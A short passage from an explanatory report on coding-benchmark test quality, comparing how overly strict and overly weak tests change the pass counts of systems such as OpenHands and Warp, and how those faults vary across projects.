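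The effect also varies between systems with similar scores. OpenHands with GPT-5 passed 359 tasks, and a June 2025 version of the coding tool Warp passed 355. With the stronger tests, OpenHands still passed 306 and Warp still passed 263. If those tests are fair, the original tests hid most of the difference between the two systems.

Such differences arise partly because overly strict tests and weak tests affect different tasks. Strict tests matter only when a system fails, and weak tests only when it passes. Leading systems fail most of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict. The two faults are also spread differently across projects. In the seven projects with at least 20 tasks, the share of tasks flagged as too strict varies only from 20% to 31%, while the share in which SWE-ABS rejected accepted patches ranges from 28% in scikit-learn to 82% in the astronomy library Astropy.

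A task can have both faults, for example when its test demands an exact message but overlooks an important case. Correcting one can make the other worse, as the 42-character limit in pytest-7205 shows. To estimate *T*, a study would have to loosen and strengthen each task's tests together and then regrade the same patches, which none of these studies did.
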